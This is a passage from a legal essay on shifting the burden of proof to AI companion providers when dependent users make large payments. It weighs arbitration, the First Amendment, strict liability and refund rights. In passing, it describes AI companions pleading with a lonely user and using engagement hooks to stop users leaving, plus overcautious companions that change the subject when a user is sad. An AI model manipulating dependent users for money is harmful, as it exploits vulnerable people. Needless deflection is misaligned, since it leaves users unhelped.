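Some of the new evidence would be paperwork made for court. A provider might pay for five-minute calls with an adviser who never asks difficult questions, or have a second AI approve everything the companion wrote. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes a check on this use of a second AI. Experts can now often identify which family a model belongs to, so a court could find out whether the reviewing AI came from the same family as the companion.

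Providers could also become too cautious, as DIGITALEUROPE predicted about the EU. An AI companion that changes the subject whenever a user says he is sad would be easy to defend in court but of little use to him. At worst, a provider might exclude the people the presumption is meant to protect, closing the accounts of users who mention a bereavement or a psychiatric illness because they are the most likely to prove dependence. To find them, it would have to infer who was lonely or ill, the same information a manipulative company would want. The law could discourage such exclusions by accepting precautions that apply to every user, such as a spending limit, as good evidence in rebuttal.

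Large companies could comply more easily. If a system for recording prompts and experiments costs $500,000 to build, that is 5 cents per user for a company with 10 million users but $25 per user for one with 20,000. A small provider could buy the system from its model's developer or share a custodian with its competitors. Exempting small providers altogether would be a mistake, because a lonely person can lose as much money to a small app as to a large one.

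American providers would also rely on arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator and usually stop users from suing as a group. An arbitrator could still apply the presumption, but the hearing would generally be private, with almost no right to appeal, so one user's case would do little to help the next. A user could argue that undue influence invalidates the clause itself. This will rarely work if she accepted the clause when she signed up, before she depended on the AI, but it might if the provider added the clause a year later. Federal law prevents states from banning such clauses outright in these cases.

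Open-weight models would cause different problems because the developer often receives no money from the user and has no record of the conversation. If a companion app uses an open model, the presumption should apply to the app's operator, which received the money. If someone runs the model on their own computer, there may be no gain for anyone to explain.

Ramakrishnan argues that liability could even encourage open release, because victims find it harder to trace harm to a model when its developer has no logs of its use. But an open model helps a claim like Tomás's in one way, because his expert can download the same weights and replay the conversation without asking the developer for access.

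### Are the triggers too vague?

Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) criticises two bills on chatbots and minors for using undefined terms such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise". It argues that companies could not know in advance what was lawful and might respond by collecting more personal information or restricting all users. It favours testable requirements for concrete product features.

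"Trust", "dependence" and "a dealing that calls for explanation" are no more precise. Courts have applied such terms for more than a century, but mostly to one gift at a time, whereas a provider has to write one policy for millions of users. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting numerical thresholds. For example, the presumption might arise only after three months of regular use, and only for payments that exceed both $1,000 in 30 days and five times the user's normal spending. Some manipulated people would fall just below those thresholds, but they could still try to prove actual undue influence.

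### Is it paternalistic?

A user may know that her companion is software and still think it is worth £6,000. Presuming that she did not choose freely can seem insulting, particularly if nobody would question her spending the same amount on golf.

The presumption wouldn't stop her from buying what she liked, however, and normally only she could ask for the money back. The objection is stronger after her death, when relatives who disapproved of the companion might sue on behalf of her estate. A provider could protect her choice by offering independent advice before a large purchase, as California does with its attorney's certificate. That would be somewhat inconvenient for people who are sure what they want.

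### Would people bring false claims?

Hay and Spier note that a claimant with a bad case may sue if the defendant bears the burden, because the defendant will pay something to avoid the cost of proving its innocence. If rebutting a false claim for $6,000 would cost a provider $30,000, it would lose less by paying the $6,000. Hay makes a similar point in a separate article, where he treats the decision to sue and the possibility of settlement as critical to where the burden should go.

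Providers can defend themselves better than that example implies. They face many similar claims, so they can reuse their logging system and experiments. They also have a reason to contest false claims, because a provider that settles every one will attract more. Courts could also require the user to prove dependence and the suspicious payment before the provider has to spend anything. Making unsuccessful claimants pay the provider's costs would discourage false claims more strongly, but it would also deter honest users. If the conditions for the presumption are loose, though, false claims could easily cancel out its benefits.

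### The First Amendment

In the United States, the most serious legal objection is that the government generally may not make speakers prove that their speech was lawful. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), California had denied veterans a property tax exemption unless they declared that they did not advocate the violent overthrow of the government, and it put the burden of proof on them. The Supreme Court held this procedure unconstitutional because people would avoid lawful speech if they feared they could not prove it was lawful. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), a businessman sued a newspaper over articles that linked him to organised crime, and state law presumed that the articles were false. The Court held that he had to prove them false, although it recognised that some people with good claims would lose as a result.

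*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) is perhaps closer to the AI presumption, because North Carolina's presumption depended on how much money the speaker made. The state presumed that a professional fundraiser's fee above 35 percent of donations was unreasonable unless the fundraiser could show otherwise. The Court struck down the rule, partly because fundraisers would have to bear the cost of litigation and the risk of a mistaken finding. In 2003 it allowed Illinois to sue fundraisers for fraud, in a case where the state bore the full burden of proof.

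Supporters of the presumption can reply that courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and that Judge Conway declined to treat it that way at an early stage of the Character.AI case. Henson finds that American courts increasingly let claims about algorithms go forward despite free-speech defences. Supporters can also distinguish *Hepps*, which concerned articles on a matter of public concern, whereas a companion chatbot's message urging a user to upgrade is private and largely commercial. Unlike North Carolina's rule, the presumption would arise only after a particular person had proved that she depended on the provider's system. American courts have also long applied the presumption to lawyers and carers, who influence people mainly by talking to them.

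These answers are reasonably good for refunds of suspicious payments, but they weaken as the rule becomes stricter. A rule that shifted only the burden of production would probably be the safest, and a rule that combined the clear and convincing standard with double damages would probably be the most vulnerable. A presumption that a chatbot had wrongfully changed someone's political opinions would be at much greater risk, because it would make a speaker disprove wrongdoing in the kind of speech the First Amendment protects most strongly.

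### Alternatives to shifting the burden

A safe harbour protects a company that takes specified precautions. The Reason Foundation proposes one for chatbot operators that take reasonable steps to disclose that the chatbot is AI, stop it from claiming to be human, and refer suicidal users to crisis services. These precautions are sensible, but they would not have helped Anna, who always knew that her companion was software. Its provider could have met every condition while the companion pleaded with her. For large payments, the safe harbour should require safeguards on the payment itself, such as independent advice or a refund offer after full disclosure.

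*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a broader bargain for AI agents, in which companies get immunity in return for outside audits and transparency. Immunity might make companies more open, but if an audit missed the problem, the victim would get nothing. A better reward for passing a thorough audit would be to return the burden of persuasion to the user, who could still win if she had the evidence.

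Direct bans are better for conduct that has no good use, such as taking an undisclosed commission for a recommendation. But bans on conversational conduct are easy to evade. If a law forbade an AI companion to beg users to stay, the companion could learn to mention something interesting just as they were leaving, which worked better than begging in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

Regulators can demand records and test a product on thousands of accounts, so they don't have to work out what went on in Anna's mind. They are the only realistic protection against small losses spread over many people. But their penalties have to be large enough to deter providers. California's law on reporting the risks of the most advanced AI caps penalties at $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). A fine also does not give Anna her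 money back unless the regulator can order refunds.

Strict liability would go further than any of the four rules, because a provider could not escape liability by proving good conduct. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues for strict liability at the frontier of AI development, which it compares to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. It also argues for punitive damages, since some disasters would cost more than any company could pay.

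Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability. If either of two disasters would bankrupt a developer, strict liability gives it no financial reason to prevent the larger one, while under negligence it might avoid paying if it had taken enough care. Geistfeld adds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would make companies insure against injuries that victims' own policies already cover, and that customers would pay for the duplicate coverage through higher prices.

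These arguments are mainly about injuries and disasters. The equivalent for Anna would be an automatic right to a refund, say within 60 days of any unusually large payment to a companion. This would be cheap to run and would spare her from discussing her loneliness in court. It would not help someone whose dependence lasted longer than the refund period, and some people would use their purchases for most of that period and then ask for the money back. Haykel also considers no-fault compensation schemes, which pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. For purchases, the people running such a scheme would have trouble telling manipulation from regret.

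Ramakrishnan's "malfunction" rule is more suitable than a presumption of undue influence where a user has died or self-harmed. If a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, the rule would let the jury infer that the developer had been negligent without further proof. The rule depends on what the chatbot did, so the family would not have to show that the developer gained anything. A court could go further and make the developer prove that it had taken reasonable care.

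For large, suspicious payments, shifting the burden of persuasion to the provider on the balance of probabilities seems the best of the four rules, provided the law first requires providers to keep the necessary records. Disclosure alone leaves the user with evidence she may not be able to interpret, and a burden of production is too easy for providers to meet. The clear and convincing standard is too hard for honest providers to meet, because even complete records will often leave real doubt about why someone spent her money. None of these rules would help users much if the provider had already filed for bankruptcy, as the provider of Character.AI did in October 2026.
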